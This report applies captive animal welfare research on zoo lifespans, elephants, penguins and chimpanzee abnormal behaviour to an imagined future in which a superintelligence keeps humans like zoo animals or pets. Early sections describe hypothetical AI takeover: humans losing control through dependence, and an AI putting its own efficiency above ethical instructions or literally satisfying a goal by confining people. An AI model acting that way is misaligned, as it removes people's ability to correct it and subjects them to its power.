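# What captive animal welfare science suggests about humans kept by a superintelligence

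## The image of humans as zoo animals, and the science it draws on

Captive animal welfare science studies how well animals live in zoos, laboratories, farms and homes. Biologists, veterinarians and psychologists developed it from the 1960s onward, and it now supplies much of the reasoning behind cage sizes, feeding routines and zoo enclosure design. Some people who expect artificial intelligence to outgrow human control picture the surviving humans as zoo animals or pets, fed and safe but with no power over what happens to them. Research on captive animals is one of the few bodies of evidence about how such a life might go.

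The machine in these pictures is a superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Here, "AI custody" means an imagined situation where humans survive, receive what they need to live, and have no power over the AI that keeps them. The "keeper" is whoever controls the captive's conditions, whether a human institution or an AI. Nobody has observed AI custody, and it may never happen, since an AI beyond human control might have no reason to keep humans. Researchers have measured many things in captive animals, but applying those measurements to people requires inference, and any claim about how an AI would behave as a keeper is an assumption.

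### Where the image comes from

The comparison predates computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, predicted in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, titled "Darwin among the Machines", that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He thought people would probably be better off than in their wild state, because the machines would need them and look after them as a farmer looks after livestock. Butler was at least half joking, and he ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine.

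The most quoted version comes from *Life* magazine. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, described a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp, push it against a platform, roll up and shove a block off the top. He asked computer scientists where such machines would lead. Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of the field, gave him some of the bleakest answers.

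The danger described in the article comes from dependence. Governments and firms hand over more and more decisions for speed and efficiency, until a computer runs a country's economy or its defences. By then nobody can unplug it, because doing so would be like cutting off the country's food. If the computer ever ranked its own efficiency above its ethical instructions, people could no longer correct it and would survive only at its discretion. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," Minsky says in Darrach's account. Minsky was describing the result of a failure to keep control. He and his colleague Seymour Papert held that engineers had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything a society needs to survive. In the same article, Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, raised a worry closer to the zoo question, that people relieved of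 work by machines might succumb to "the diseases of leisure".

There are reasons to doubt the wording of the sentence about pets. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says the robot could roam the Moon for months. He also reports that Minsky forecast a machine of average human intelligence within three to eight years, which many of Minsky's colleagues thought too soon. Minsky later complained that the magazine had misquoted him. Historians usually take that complaint to be about the forecast, and it is unclear whether he also meant the sentence about pets. It seems safest to treat that sentence as one that Darrach attributed to Minsky.

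In a 1987 interview with *Omni* magazine, Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, imagined a time when people would be "to robots what dogs are to humans". The headline of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents this as a warning, but the article presents it as a picture of companionship, mutual love and loyalty. The quote alone supports neither reading. It specifies only the gap between robots and humans, and people treat dogs in very different ways, from letting them sleep on the bed to keeping them on a chain.

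The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a dozen ways the world might look after superintelligence arrives. In one of them, an all-powerful AI acts as zookeeper and keeps some humans for much the same reason that people preserve pandas and vintage computers, as curiosities that take few resources to maintain. The inhabitants get food, safety and enough enrichment to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark expects them to resent their situation, since zoos run by humans put visitors before pandas. He also describes how a friendly AI could produce a similar result if its designers told it to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. The AI might comply by confining them to something like a pleasant factory, with good nutrition, virtual reality and recreational drugs, and use the rest of the planet for other things.

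Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the image to a much larger audience in September 2026, when he told Britain's Channel 4 News that AIs might build "zoos" or "preserves" for scientific purposes. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* (2026) presents this as a firm prediction in its headline, but in the outlet's own summary he warns only that AI could make humanity a protected curiosity. One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with colleagues in 2025, includes a related image of engineered humanlike creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves.

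The timing helps to explain the attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people had discovered that same week that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Compared with extinction, a zoo looks like one of the better outcomes, as Minsky's "if we're lucky" also implies. Other researchers doubt that any of this is close. In a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%. The two also differed over how well AIs would treat people they vastly outnumber and outthink, and over how reassuring it is that current AIs mostly seem nice.

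### Zoo, laboratory, pet home and reserve

Writers on AI tend to use "zoo" and "pet" interchangeably. The difference matters when drawing on animal research, because zoos and pet owners keep animals for different purposes, and those purposes shape the animals' daily lives.

Zoos keep animals for visitors to see, and the better modern ones also aim to conserve species. They have to house the animals where people can see them, and they often decide which ones may breed. Laboratories keep animals to learn from them. Their staff hold diet, light and temperature constant, and usually kill the animals when the experiment ends. They may take great care of the animals until then, but the experiment limits what they can provide. For example, standard mouse rooms are kept at roughly 20 to 24°C, which is comfortable for clothed staff, but a resting mouse given a choice will settle somewhere near 30°C.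 Few keepers noticed that generations of laboratory mice, though well fed and safe from predators, were mildly cold.

People keep pets for company. Pets can get affection and, in rich countries, very good medical care, but they depend on the competence, budget and moods of a single household, which decides when they go out, whether they breed and often when they die. On a reserve, managers protect a population and mostly leave individuals alone. The animals find their own food and mates, and some starve or are killed by predators. Managers fence the animals in and occasionally intervene, for example by moving lions between small South African reserves to prevent inbreeding.

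Minsky and Shannon compare the keeper to a pet owner, and Tegmark compares it to a zookeeper. Kokotajlo's phrase describes a place laid out like a reserve but used as a laboratory. Someone living there might have a town, a family and a forest and still be an experimental subject. So a result from polar bears in a small enclosure may apply very little to humans in a preserve the size of Wales, and rather more to humans in a research facility.

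### What welfare scientists study

Welfare is how well an animal's life goes for the animal. Scientists judge it mainly from the animal's health, its behaviour and the feelings they infer. A tiger can be a success for the zoo, drawing crowds, breeding on schedule and reaching old age, and still have poor welfare.

Animal welfare science is usually traced to a public controversy over farming. In 1964 Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* described British factory farms, and the following year a government committee under the zoologist Francis Rogers Brambell recommended that farm animals should at least have room to stand up, lie down, turn around, groom themselves and stretch their limbs. The committee's list covered what keepers should provide, but researchers have since moved toward measuring the animals themselves, because two animals in identical housing can fare quite differently.

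Animal welfare scientists have never fully agreed on what to measure. Some give most weight to biological functioning, such as growth, fertility and freedom from disease. Others ask whether the animal can live as its species evolved to. The most common view now is probably that feelings matter most, and that health and natural behaviour matter largely because they affect feelings. The Five Domains model, a widely used framework, reflects this view. It grades an animal's physical and behavioural circumstances and infers its mental state from them.

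Scientists call such a feeling an affective state, meaning one that is pleasant or unpleasant, such as fear, boredom or contentment. No instrument can measure affective states directly in animals or people. People can report theirs, but researchers have to infer those of animals from indirect signs.

One way to measure how much an animal wants something is to make it work for access. In experiments published in 2001, Georgia Mason and colleagues gave farmed mink several extra compartments behind doors that the experimenters could make heavier. The mink pushed hardest to reach a pool of water. When the experimenters shut them out of it, their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose about as much as when they went without food. The mink came from a long line bred in cages, so their desire for a pool had survived many generations without one.

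Another method tests for the animal equivalent of pessimism. Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl (2004) taught rats that pressing a lever after one tone brought food, and that pressing it after a different tone brought a burst of unpleasant noise. They then kept some of the rats in unpredictable housing, with small annoyances such as damp bedding at irregular times. When they played tones in between the two, these rats were slower and less likely to press the lever than the others, as if they expected the worse outcome. Anxious and depressed people make similar judgements.

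Neither method is conclusive. If an animal works hard for something, it wants that thing, but it may not suffer without it. Hormone levels alone are weaker evidence, since cortisol also rises during exercise and mating. Researchers trust a conclusion more when several kinds of evidence support it.

### How zoo keeping changed

Nineteenth-century zoos mostly kept animals in small barred cages, often in rows that grouped related species as a museum would. Early in the twentieth century, to prevent infection, many zoos turned to tile and concrete that keepers could hose down. These enclosures kept animals cleaner but left them with nothing to do.

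Carl Hagenbeck, a German animal dealer, opened a park near Hamburg in 1907 where he replaced bars with hidden moats and artificial rock, so that visitors saw lions in an apparently open landscape. The history of zoos also includes humans exhibiting other humans. Hagenbeck had made money from touring exhibitions of people from Africa, Asia and the Arctic, and in 1906 the Bronx Zoo in New York exhibited a Congolese man, Ota Benga, in its monkey house until protests by Black clergymen ended the display.

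Heini Hediger, who directed zoos in Bern, Basel and Zurich, supplied the theory that Hagenbeck's scenery lacked. In work published from the 1940s, he argued that wild animals are not free in the way visitors imagine, because their needs and rivals keep them within a territory, where they move along fixed routes. He thought the size of a captive animal's space mattered less than having the right things in it, including somewhere to hide and something to do. His argument is still the basis of the case for good zoos.

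Two conflicting approaches to keeping zoo animals developed in the 1970s. In Portland, Oregon, the psychologist Hal Markowitz gave animals devices to operate, such as levers that gibbons could pull to earn food. In Seattle, the Woodland Park Zoo built a densely planted gorilla exhibit that was meant to resemble the animals' home and make visitors feel like guests in it. Critics of Markowitz found his machinery unnatural. But a planted exhibit can look natural to visitors while the animal spends much of its time in a bare night room, or behind a wire that keeps it off the plants.

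These efforts led to environmental enrichment, which means changing animals' housing or routine to give them more to do, choose or explore. Good zoos now treat it as a standard part of animal care, and since 1985 American law has required research facilities to provide for the psychological well-being of their primates. Practice still varies widely. The Association of Zoos and Aquariums, an American body that inspects and accredits its members, says they make up less than a tenth of the country's licensed animal exhibitors.

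### The question, and three answers

In this report, "well-provisioned captivity" means a life with food, safety, medical care and adequate space, where someone other than the captive decides how much of each is enough. The term describes what the keeper supplies and leaves open how the captive fares, as the example of the cold mice shows. A superintelligent keeper could presumably supply all four better than any zoo. It might also notice if its captives were cold, but that it would care is an assumption.

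The question is whether humans in well-provisioned AI custody would flourish or live in chronic distress. Three positions are on offer:

- Good care is enough: a captive with its needs met and a stimulating place to live can do as well as its wild relatives or better, and humans could too.
- Captivity harms however good the care: confinement and the loss of control over one's life cause lasting distress, at least in some species, and humans are probably among them.
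- Welfare is the wrong test: even contented captives would suffer domination, which is subjection to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it.

Measurements on animals can support or weaken the claim that good care is enough, and the claim that captivity does harm however good the care. They bear much less on the claim that welfare is the wrong test, because people who make that claim have in mind a pet that is happy, healthy and well loved.

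## The case that well-kept captives can flourish

People who think good care is enough often begin by questioning how free wild animals are. Hediger (1964) made the classic version of this argument in *Wild Animals in Captivity*, first published in German in 1942. He described a wild animal as walking fixed routes, at much the same hours each day, between the few places in its territory where it sleeps, drinks, feeds, hides or leaves its scent. Hunger and fear of predators keep it to this timetable, and if it leaves its territory or its place in a social hierarchy, it usually has to fight. Time magazine, reviewing the English edition, summed up this life as "restricted routines punctuated by terror".

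If animals range widely mainly because their food and water are scattered, an animal whose food arrives every day needs less space. Hediger concluded that an enclosure can serve as a territory if it contains the fixed points that matter to the species. Animals scent-mark such enclosures, defend them against intruders and sometimes return after escaping, which he took as signs that they accept the enclosures as their own. He used the term "flight distance" for how close a person can come before the animal runs. In a cage shallower than that distance, the animal can never get far enough from visitors to relax, so the keeper has to provide more depth or tame the animal. He recommended training to relieve boredom, because he thought it gave captives new interests in poor surroundings.

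Many welfare scientists would still accept most of this. Wolfensohn, Shotton and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of Welfare in Zoo Animals*, warn against treating the wild as the standard for a good captive life. They advise zoos to keep some parts of it, such as foraging, exploring and choosing, and to leave out stressors such as predators. But Hediger's argument shows only that wild animals live under constraint, not that a keeper's constraints are no worse for them. An antelope hemmed in by rivals can challenge them again and may win, but it cannot move a fence. Some species may also range widely for reasons other than food.

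### Cochrane on liberty

Hediger leaves open whether confinement itself harms an animal that has everything else it wants. Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argues that for most animals it does not. He thinks their interest in liberty is only instrumental, meaning that liberty is good for them when it helps them get other things, such as food, company or relief from pain. If their interest were intrinsic, losing liberty would harm them even when they lost nothing else. On his view, a cage that makes a parrot miserable harms it, but a large aviary where it neither suffers nor has its desires frustrated does not.

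Cochrane treats persons differently because they are autonomous agents, meaning they can form an idea of a good life, revise it and act on it. Anyone who runs a person's life for her takes over that role, even if she is content with the result. So a contented slave is wronged, even though a contented cow may not be. In a later book, he concludes that people may own and use animals, as long as they do not kill them or make them suffer.

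Cochrane's argument is probably the best philosophical defence of good zoos, but it excludes human ones. Extending "good care is enough" to people requires one of two further premises. The first, which Cochrane would reject, is that autonomy matters to people only through how their lives feel to them. The second, which he does not discuss, is that a keeper could leave its captives plenty of autonomy. The second seems more promising. People in AI custody would by definition have no power over the AI, but they might still choose their work, friends, religion and partners, as many people with no political power do now. Whether that is enough depends on whether choices that someone else could cancel at any time count as a person's own, which is the objection about domination.

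Other philosophers think Cochrane sets the bar for liberty too high. Valéry Giroux, in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, holds that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty worth protecting, whether or not it can reflect on its idea of the good. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and animal welfare*, complain that people on both sides mostly trade intuitions about what matters to animals. Researchers can at least measure how long captives live.

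### Do captives live longer?

Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. They used published life tables for the wild animals, which show how many survive to each age, and built matching tables for the zoo animals from records that zoos around the world pool through the non-profit Species360. They defined longevity as the age by which 90% of the animals that reached their first birthday had died, so that one exceptionally old animal could not distort the result. They also corrected for related species tending to have similar lifespans.

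The zoo animals lived longer in 84% of the species, including every carnivore. The gains were largest for fast-living species, which breed early, have many young and tend to die young in the wild. Slow-living species, which mature late and have few young, gained least, and some did slightly worse in zoos. A line plotting zoo longevity against wild longevity had a slope of 0.33 for males and 0.35 for females. The slope would have been 1 if zoos had lengthened every species' life equally.

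Tidière and colleagues attribute this to zoos removing predators, hunger and disease, which kill many adults of fast-living species but few of slow-living ones. This explains why slow-living species gain little, but it does not explain as well why species with a low adult death rate in the wild typically had a higher one in zoos. Zoos seem to have introduced some new risks for these species. Errors in the wild figures could account for part of the pattern, because they tend to flatten the line relating death rates in zoos to those in the wild. The figures for long-lived species are also out of date, because the researchers could include only generations that had almost entirely died out.

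Humans are among the slowest-living mammals, and people in rich countries already have most of what a zoo provides. A superintelligent keeper could still lengthen their lives, but mainly through better medicine, and the zoo comparison provides little evidence about that.

Marine mammals are a useful test because critics of zoos often cite them. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (Tidière, Colchero and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,864 harbour seals, California sea lions, polar bears and bottlenose dolphins, with records going back to 1829. Before 1990, one-year-olds in zoos could expect to live about as long as those in the wild, except for polar bears, which already lived longer in zoos. From 2005 to 2020, life expectancy in zoos was 1.65 to 3.55 times the wild figure, depending on species and sex. Mortality in the first year of life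 fell from 22–51% before 1990 to 8–26%.

There are reasons for caution. Many of the researchers work for zoos or zoo associations. SeaWorld, one of the best-known keepers of marine mammals, does not contribute to the database, and neither do some unaccredited zoos where care may be worse. The wild figures come from a few places, including a Florida lagoon where human activity has damaged the dolphins' health, although the result was similar with a second dolphin population. Survival estimates for dolphins also vary a good deal. According to *An update on captive cetacean welfare*, dolphins in American facilities live 28.2 years on average, longer than in two of the three wild populations that researchers compared them with. Still, it seems fairly safe to say that survival in zoos has improved greatly and, for these four species, now exceeds survival in the wild populations that scientists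 have studied.

### The elephants

Elephants are the main counterexample. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) used data on more than 4,500 animals to compare females in European zoos with two populations that had some protection: wild African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, and Asian elephants that haul timber for Myanmar's state logging enterprise. African females born in zoos had a median lifespan of 16.9 years, against 56.0 in Amboseli, or 35.9 if elephants killed by people are included. Asian females born in zoos had a median lifespan of 18.9 years, against 41.7 for females born in captivity in the timber camps.

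Young elephants accounted for much of the Asian gap. In zoos, a first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to age one, compared with 83% in the timber camps. Asian elephants born in zoos also died earlier as adults than wild-born ones, which zoos had typically imported at about age three. Clubb and colleagues took this to mean that the damage happens before birth or in early infancy. They also found that moving an Asian elephant between zoos raised its risk of death for four years, and they suspected stress, obesity or both. Georgia Mason, one of the researchers, says in Science News' *Study raises worries for zoo-born elephants* that members of the group had different attitudes toward zoos but agreed that zoos should be able to show that keeping elephants does not raise the animals' risk of dying.

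The timber elephants are also captives. Their handlers tame them at about the age of four, and *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* reports that their death rate rises by more than half between the ages of three and four. The untamed Amboseli elephants show no such peak. The timber elephants work under human orders but forage in the forest when off duty. They still outlived zoo elephants by a wide margin in the 2008 comparison, so that comparison does not show that captivity itself shortens elephants' lives. It fits Hediger's view that the quality of an enclosure matters more than the fact of being enclosed, although it also suggests that zoos were providing the wrong kind of enclosure.

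Later data are more favorable to zoos. In *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship*, Scherer and colleagues (2023) followed European and North American zoo elephants from 1910 onward. They found that adult survival had improved in both species, but survival below the age of ten had not changed significantly since 1960. Zoo elephants now survived better than some populations outside zoos and worse than others.

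A study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants, led by Fiona Sach of ZSL, the charity that runs London Zoo, found that life expectancy from 1992 to 2024 was up to 21% higher for females and up to 44% higher for males than in the previous three decades (ZSL 2026). It also found that survival now matched or exceeded that of elephants in Kenya's Amboseli and Samburu and in Myanmar's timber industry. Infant survival rose less, by 6% to 7% for African elephants and 1% for Asian females, according to Species360's *ZIMS in Research*. Because elephants live so long, the researchers expect the full effect of recent changes in care to take several more decades to appear.

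Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, disputes how much this shows. He works for Born Free, which campaigns to end elephant keeping in British zoos. He notes that average life expectancy in the new data is still only 30 to 40 years, and that infant survival remains lower in zoos than in the comparison populations for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes. He also objects that the researchers included deaths caused by people when calculating survival in the wild African populations.

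That last objection matters because, in the 2008 figures, human-caused deaths cut the median lifespan in Amboseli by about twenty years. Zoo elephants can therefore live as long as a wild population that loses many animals to people and still die much younger than wild elephants that people leave alone. Human-caused deaths should count when deciding where a particular elephant would be safer, but probably not when judging whether zoos meet elephants' needs. The new data do not settle that second question.

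### Why a long life does not prove a good one

Early death is fairly good evidence that something is wrong with an animal's life. Barren laboratory housing appears to raise death rates in rodents. Long life is weaker evidence that an animal is doing well, because much of what makes a life unpleasant isn't fatal. A zoo vet can keep an arthritic animal alive for years when it would soon have died in the wild. Zoos also decide when to put old animals down, so zoo lifespans partly reflect euthanasia policy.

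Zoo animals can do well on one measure of welfare and badly on another. Every carnivore species that Tidière and colleagues examined in 2016 lived longer in zoos than in the wild, but carnivores are also especially prone to abnormal behaviour in zoos. Lewis cites a 2021 report, commissioned by the British government, that found foot problems in 74% of the country's zoo elephants. Great apes in zoos usually outlive their wild relatives, but *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* found that many are overweight and argues that zoos should aim for healthy years instead of ever longer lives.

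King penguins provide the clearest measurements of this kind. *Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (Cristofari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the survival of 305 zoo penguins and 1,895 wild ones. Median survival was nearly 21 years in zoos and 13.5 years in the wild, and zoo penguins had less than half the risk of dying at any given age. But zoo penguins aged faster biologically, as estimated from chemical marks on their DNA that change as they get older. Céline Le Bohec, one of the researchers, says in SciTechDaily's *Penguins in Zoos Age Faster Than Their Wild Counterparts* that a 15-year-old zoo penguin has the body of a wild 20-year-old.

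The researchers link the faster ageing to constant food, little exercise and disrupted natural rhythms, and see a parallel with people in rich countries. The penguins lived longer because they had vets and no predators. They were in worse physical shape for their age, and neither result shows whether they enjoyed themselves.

Survival data therefore mainly help to answer objections to captivity. They refute the claim that captivity in general shortens animals' lives, and they show that a good keeper can meet at least some needs, including those that kill when unmet. Showing that captives can flourish requires evidence about behaviour and feelings. Wolfensohn and colleagues report that reviews of such evidence support the qualified claim that wild animals in captivity may reach high welfare if they can engage with their surroundings, have good company and get their basic physical and psychological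 needs met.

### A better keeper than any zoo

The hopeful view of AI custody extrapolates from the history of zoos. As keepers learned what their animals needed, the animals, including marine mammals, lived longer. Roller, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *The historical development of juvenile mortality and adult longevity in zoo-kept carnivores*, found falling death rates among young animals across 95 carnivore species over seventy years. A superintelligence would know far more than any zoo's staff, so it could presumably improve its care faster and further.

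Some of the remaining failures of zoos do come from a lack of knowledge. Among 247 Asian elephants that were born in European zoos between 1985 and 2020 and survived their first month, a herpesvirus caused 33 of the 63 deaths, according to *Elephant Endotheliotropic Herpesvirus Impact in the European Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Population*. The zoos had no reliable way to prevent the disease. Other failures come from a lack of money or staff. A keeper with a dozen enclosures to clean cannot watch each animal all day, and few city zoos can afford enough land for a forest. A superintelligence might give every captive constant individual attention and as much land as it chose to spare.

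The AI could also ask people what they want. Animals cannot describe their feelings, so much of welfare science consists of indirect tests, like the weighted doors that the mink had to push. Wolfensohn and colleagues suggest that zoos could give animals switches for temperature, light and humidity, and perhaps tools for conveying their needs to keepers. Humans can already say that they are cold, or lonely, or would like to move to another town. Because people want different things, the AI could run many kinds of settlement and let people move between them. This would also partly answer Cochrane's reason for treating persons differently, since people who choose among many ways of life are still pursuing their own idea of the good.

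Some people have found the prospect of being kept by machines attractive. Early in 2015, Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, wondered in public whether machines would treat people as pets or as ants. By June, at a technology conference in Austin, Texas, he had come to like the idea of being a pet. He expected the machines to be clever enough to see that they had to preserve nature, including humans, and said that people would want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. He added that he had started feeding his own dog fillet steak, because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated. He was partly joking, and he thought all this was hundreds of years away.

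The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a more ambitious version in his books about the Culture, a society where AIs called Minds run almost everything and people live for centuries in comfort, doing as they please. Banks said he would like to live there. Characters who dislike the Culture see its humans as pets, but these humans can change their bodies, take up any occupation or leave, which makes Banks's picture more appealing than Wozniak's.

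The weakest step in the argument is the assumption, for which there is no evidence, that a superintelligence in control of humans would use its knowledge for their benefit. Even if Wozniak were right that it would preserve nature, individual humans might not benefit, because preserving nature means preserving populations, and a reserve can do that while individual animals starve.

The improvement in zoos is real, but zoos did not improve on their own. In their 2023 paper on marine mammals, Tidière and colleagues list American laws from the 1960s and 1970s, accreditation standards and professional networks among the developments that probably helped. Scherer and colleagues think the critical 2008 elephant paper may have prompted many of the later studies of elephant welfare and changes in elephant management. People outside the zoos could publish embarrassing figures, pass laws and stop buying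 tickets. Humans in AI custody would have no one outside to do this for them, and by definition could not force the keeper to change. A superintelligence might correct its own mistakes without outside pressure, but the history of zoos gives no reason to expect it.

It is also unclear how well a superintelligence would understand its captives. Hediger told keepers to put themselves in the animal's position and foresee its needs. A human can do this for a chimpanzee partly because both get hungry, cold and lonely. An AI might know far more biology and psychology than any human but have none of these experiences. Enough knowledge would plausibly make up for the lack of experience, but nobody has tested this with such a keeper.

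Asking the captives would help, though people who depend on a keeper for everything may tell it what they think it wants to hear. The keeper would also have to decide what to do when they ask for something harmful. Wolfensohn and colleagues point out that animals tend to choose what is rewarding in the short term, so unlimited food makes them obese. They advise zoos to weigh an animal's choices against long-term harm. Cochrane's argument implies that people should do this weighing for themselves. A keeper that always complied might let its captives ruin their health, but one that overruled them for their own good would be making decisions that Cochrane thinks they have an interest in making themselves. Doctors face a milder version of this problem, but their patients can go to another doctor.

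## The case that captivity brings chronic distress even with good care

People who think captivity harms animals even with good care argue that animals need to do things, and that supplying the result of an activity may leave the urge to perform it as strong as before. They attribute the harm to mismatch, the gap between the conditions in which a species evolved and those in which people keep it. The case for good zoos, by contrast, treats an animal's needs as things a keeper can supply.

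### The mismatch argument

The argument starts from how evolution shapes behaviour. Animals that searched, dug, climbed and hid left more offspring, so natural selection favoured the urge to do these things, whether or not the animals understood their purpose. That urge can persist after a keeper has removed the need for the behaviour.

In some cases, an animal has to perform a behaviour to satisfy the urge, even if it already has the usual result. A sow about to give birth will root and paw at a bare concrete floor as if she were building a nest, and sows given ready-made nests in experiments kept building. Hens on wire floors go through the motions of dust bathing without any dust.

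A typical enclosure gives such urges few outlets. Food comes in a bowl, the ground is too hard to dig, and the zoo picks the animal's companions. An urge that keeps returning with no outlet frustrates the animal, and an animal with little to do for most of the day is probably bored. More food or better medicine will not relieve this distress, because a shortage doesn't cause it, and it may last as long as the captivity does.

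This argument holds for only some behaviours. Zebras run from lions because they see lions, and nobody supposes that a zoo zebra is frustrated because nothing chases it. If Hediger was right that animals range widely mainly because their food is scattered, then ranging is also a response to circumstances, and a well-fed animal would not be frustrated just because it can't range. So critics of captivity have to make the argument one behaviour at a time, and experimenters have tested only a few behaviours in a few species.

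Keepers can also give animals outlets for the behaviors they are driven to perform. *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment*, a research review, links feather plucking in captive parrots to a lack of opportunities to forage and to handle things with their feet. A zoo can let parrots forage by hiding their food. To show that captivity does harm even with good care, critics need to show that some of these behaviors are impossible in any enclosure, or that zoos that try hard to provide outlets still fail.

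Applying the argument to humans is an inference, and the list of urges is partly guesswork. Plausible candidates include the urges to provide for one's children, earn other people's respect and be needed. A superintelligent keeper that did everything better than people would remove the practical reason for acting on many of these urges. But people who can afford to buy fish still go fishing, and people near supermarkets grow vegetables. Their urges have outlasted the need, as we would expect if the argument is right, and they have found ways to act on them without much help.

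### Forty chimpanzees in six zoos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, so a good test is whether chimpanzees in good zoos behave normally. Birkett and Newton-Fisher (2011), in *How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?*, chose six accredited zoos in the United States and Britain from a list that gave no information about their chimpanzees or housing. They studied one social group at each zoo, 40 animals in all. All were adolescents or adults living with other chimpanzees, which they expected to show the least abnormal behaviour. Some were born in the wild, and others came from laboratories, the pet trade or entertainment.

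Between December 2008 and May 2010, Lucy Birkett watched each chimpanzee for 30 hours, for a total of 1,200 hours. She stood in the public viewing areas, usually followed one animal for half an hour at a time, and wrote down everything it did. This continuous recording picks up brief acts that an observer checking at intervals would miss. When an animal went out of sight, she extended the session to make up the lost minutes.

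The researchers counted a behaviour as abnormal if wild chimpanzees never or rarely do it. They listed 37 such behaviours, including rocking, pacing, pulling out hair, eating faeces, and vomiting food and eating it again. Some of these are stereotypic, meaning they are repetitive and linked to frustration, repeated attempts to cope or altered brain function.

All 40 chimpanzees showed at least two of the abnormal behaviours on the list. The median was five, and one animal showed 14. The most common was eating their own faeces (83% of the animals), followed by plucking their own hair (58%), rocking (53%) and repetitive grooming (50%). Eight chimpanzees, in four of the groups, bit themselves, and only two paced.

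Most of the chimpanzees spent little time on abnormal behaviour. The median animal did something abnormal 1.45 times an hour and spent 79 of its 1,800 observed minutes this way, or 4.4%, but individuals ranged from 0.1% to 62.4%. One spent 995 minutes on repetitive lip movements, such as blowing air through the lips. Among the animals that rocked, the median was only two minutes, but one rocked for 574.

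Birkett and Newton-Fisher found no significant effect of age, sex, upbringing or previous housing, and no significant difference between the six groups. They concluded that an individual's history might explain extreme cases, but that "captivity itself may be fundamental as a causal factor" in the low-level abnormal behaviour they saw in every group. They explain this with a version of the mismatch argument. Wild chimpanzees choose their companions and mates, as far as rivals allow, and decide where to go and what to eat. They process many kinds of food, hunt, and travel through varied country. Even in the best enclosures, zoo chimpanzees can do little of this and have fewer problems to solve.

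The study found no significant differences between the groups, but with only three to 11 animals in each, its tests could easily have missed a real one. Group medians ranged from 0.6 to 3.2 abnormal acts an hour. The tests could also have missed an effect of upbringing, since only nine of the chimpanzees were known to have been raised by people. So the data do not rule out that housing or early life explains a good deal of the abnormal behaviour.

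### The comparison with the wild

Newton-Fisher had also followed wild chimpanzees in Uganda for 1,023 hours, using the same recording method, and saw none of the 37 behaviours. He had not published those data. Other researchers had reported 17 of the 37 in the wild, though rarely, and some chimpanzees in at least six wild populations eat faeces. Few studies of wild chimpanzees record how often these behaviours occur, so Birkett and Newton-Fisher could not formally compare the rates. They note that nobody has reported rates in the wild like those they saw in zoos.

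Their definition explains part of the contrast. A behaviour was listed because it was rare or absent in the wild, so a sample of wild chimpanzees would inevitably show little of it. The useful finding is how much of it the zoo animals did. The list is also broad, including clapping, spitting, mating with a close relative and making aggressive displays at humans. Some of these may reflect only that the zoo housed relatives together or that visitors were standing at the glass. Ten of the entries came from Birkett's own observations of these chimpanzees.

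Most of what the zoo chimpanzees did was normal, meaning that wild chimpanzees do it too. A later survey, *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) in U.S. Zoos, Sanctuaries, and Research Facilities*, covered 1,122 animals. Staff had seen 94.3% of them use tools in the previous two years and 85.7% groom others, but only 58.9% build a nest, which wild chimpanzees do almost every night from an early age. Captivity evidently blocks some natural behaviours far more than others. The survey does not show that the animals that never build nests miss doing so. Young chimpanzees learn a lot about nests by watching their mothers, and an animal that never learned may have no strong urge to build one. But some urges need no teaching, as the farmed mink's desire for a pool suggests.

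### What the keepers reported

Jacobson, Ross and Bloomsmith (2016), in *Characterizing abnormal behavior in a large population of zoo-housed chimpanzees*, tested the claim that every zoo chimpanzee behaves abnormally. They sent an online questionnaire to keepers, curators and managers at accredited American zoos and analysed the answers for 165 chimpanzees at 26 zoos. For each animal, staff marked which of six kinds of abnormal behaviour they had seen at least once in the previous two years, and they could add others.

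The staff reported abnormal behaviour in 64% of the chimpanzees. The most common kinds were coprophagy (eating faeces), in 41%, and hair plucking, in 32%. Fewer than 10% rocked, and fewer than 10% injured themselves. When Jacobson and colleagues left out the animals whose only abnormal behaviour was coprophagy, the figure fell from 64% to 48%.

Jacobson and colleagues counted coprophagy (eating faeces) separately because chimpanzees seem to learn it from one another, and wild ones do it too. If distress caused it, it should be more common among chimpanzees taken from their mothers, since early separation is known to damage them. In the survey it was more common among mother-reared chimpanzees, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Mother-reared animals spend more time with other chimpanzees and so have more chances to pick up the habit. But chimpanzees born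 in laboratories were also more likely to eat faeces than wild-born ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

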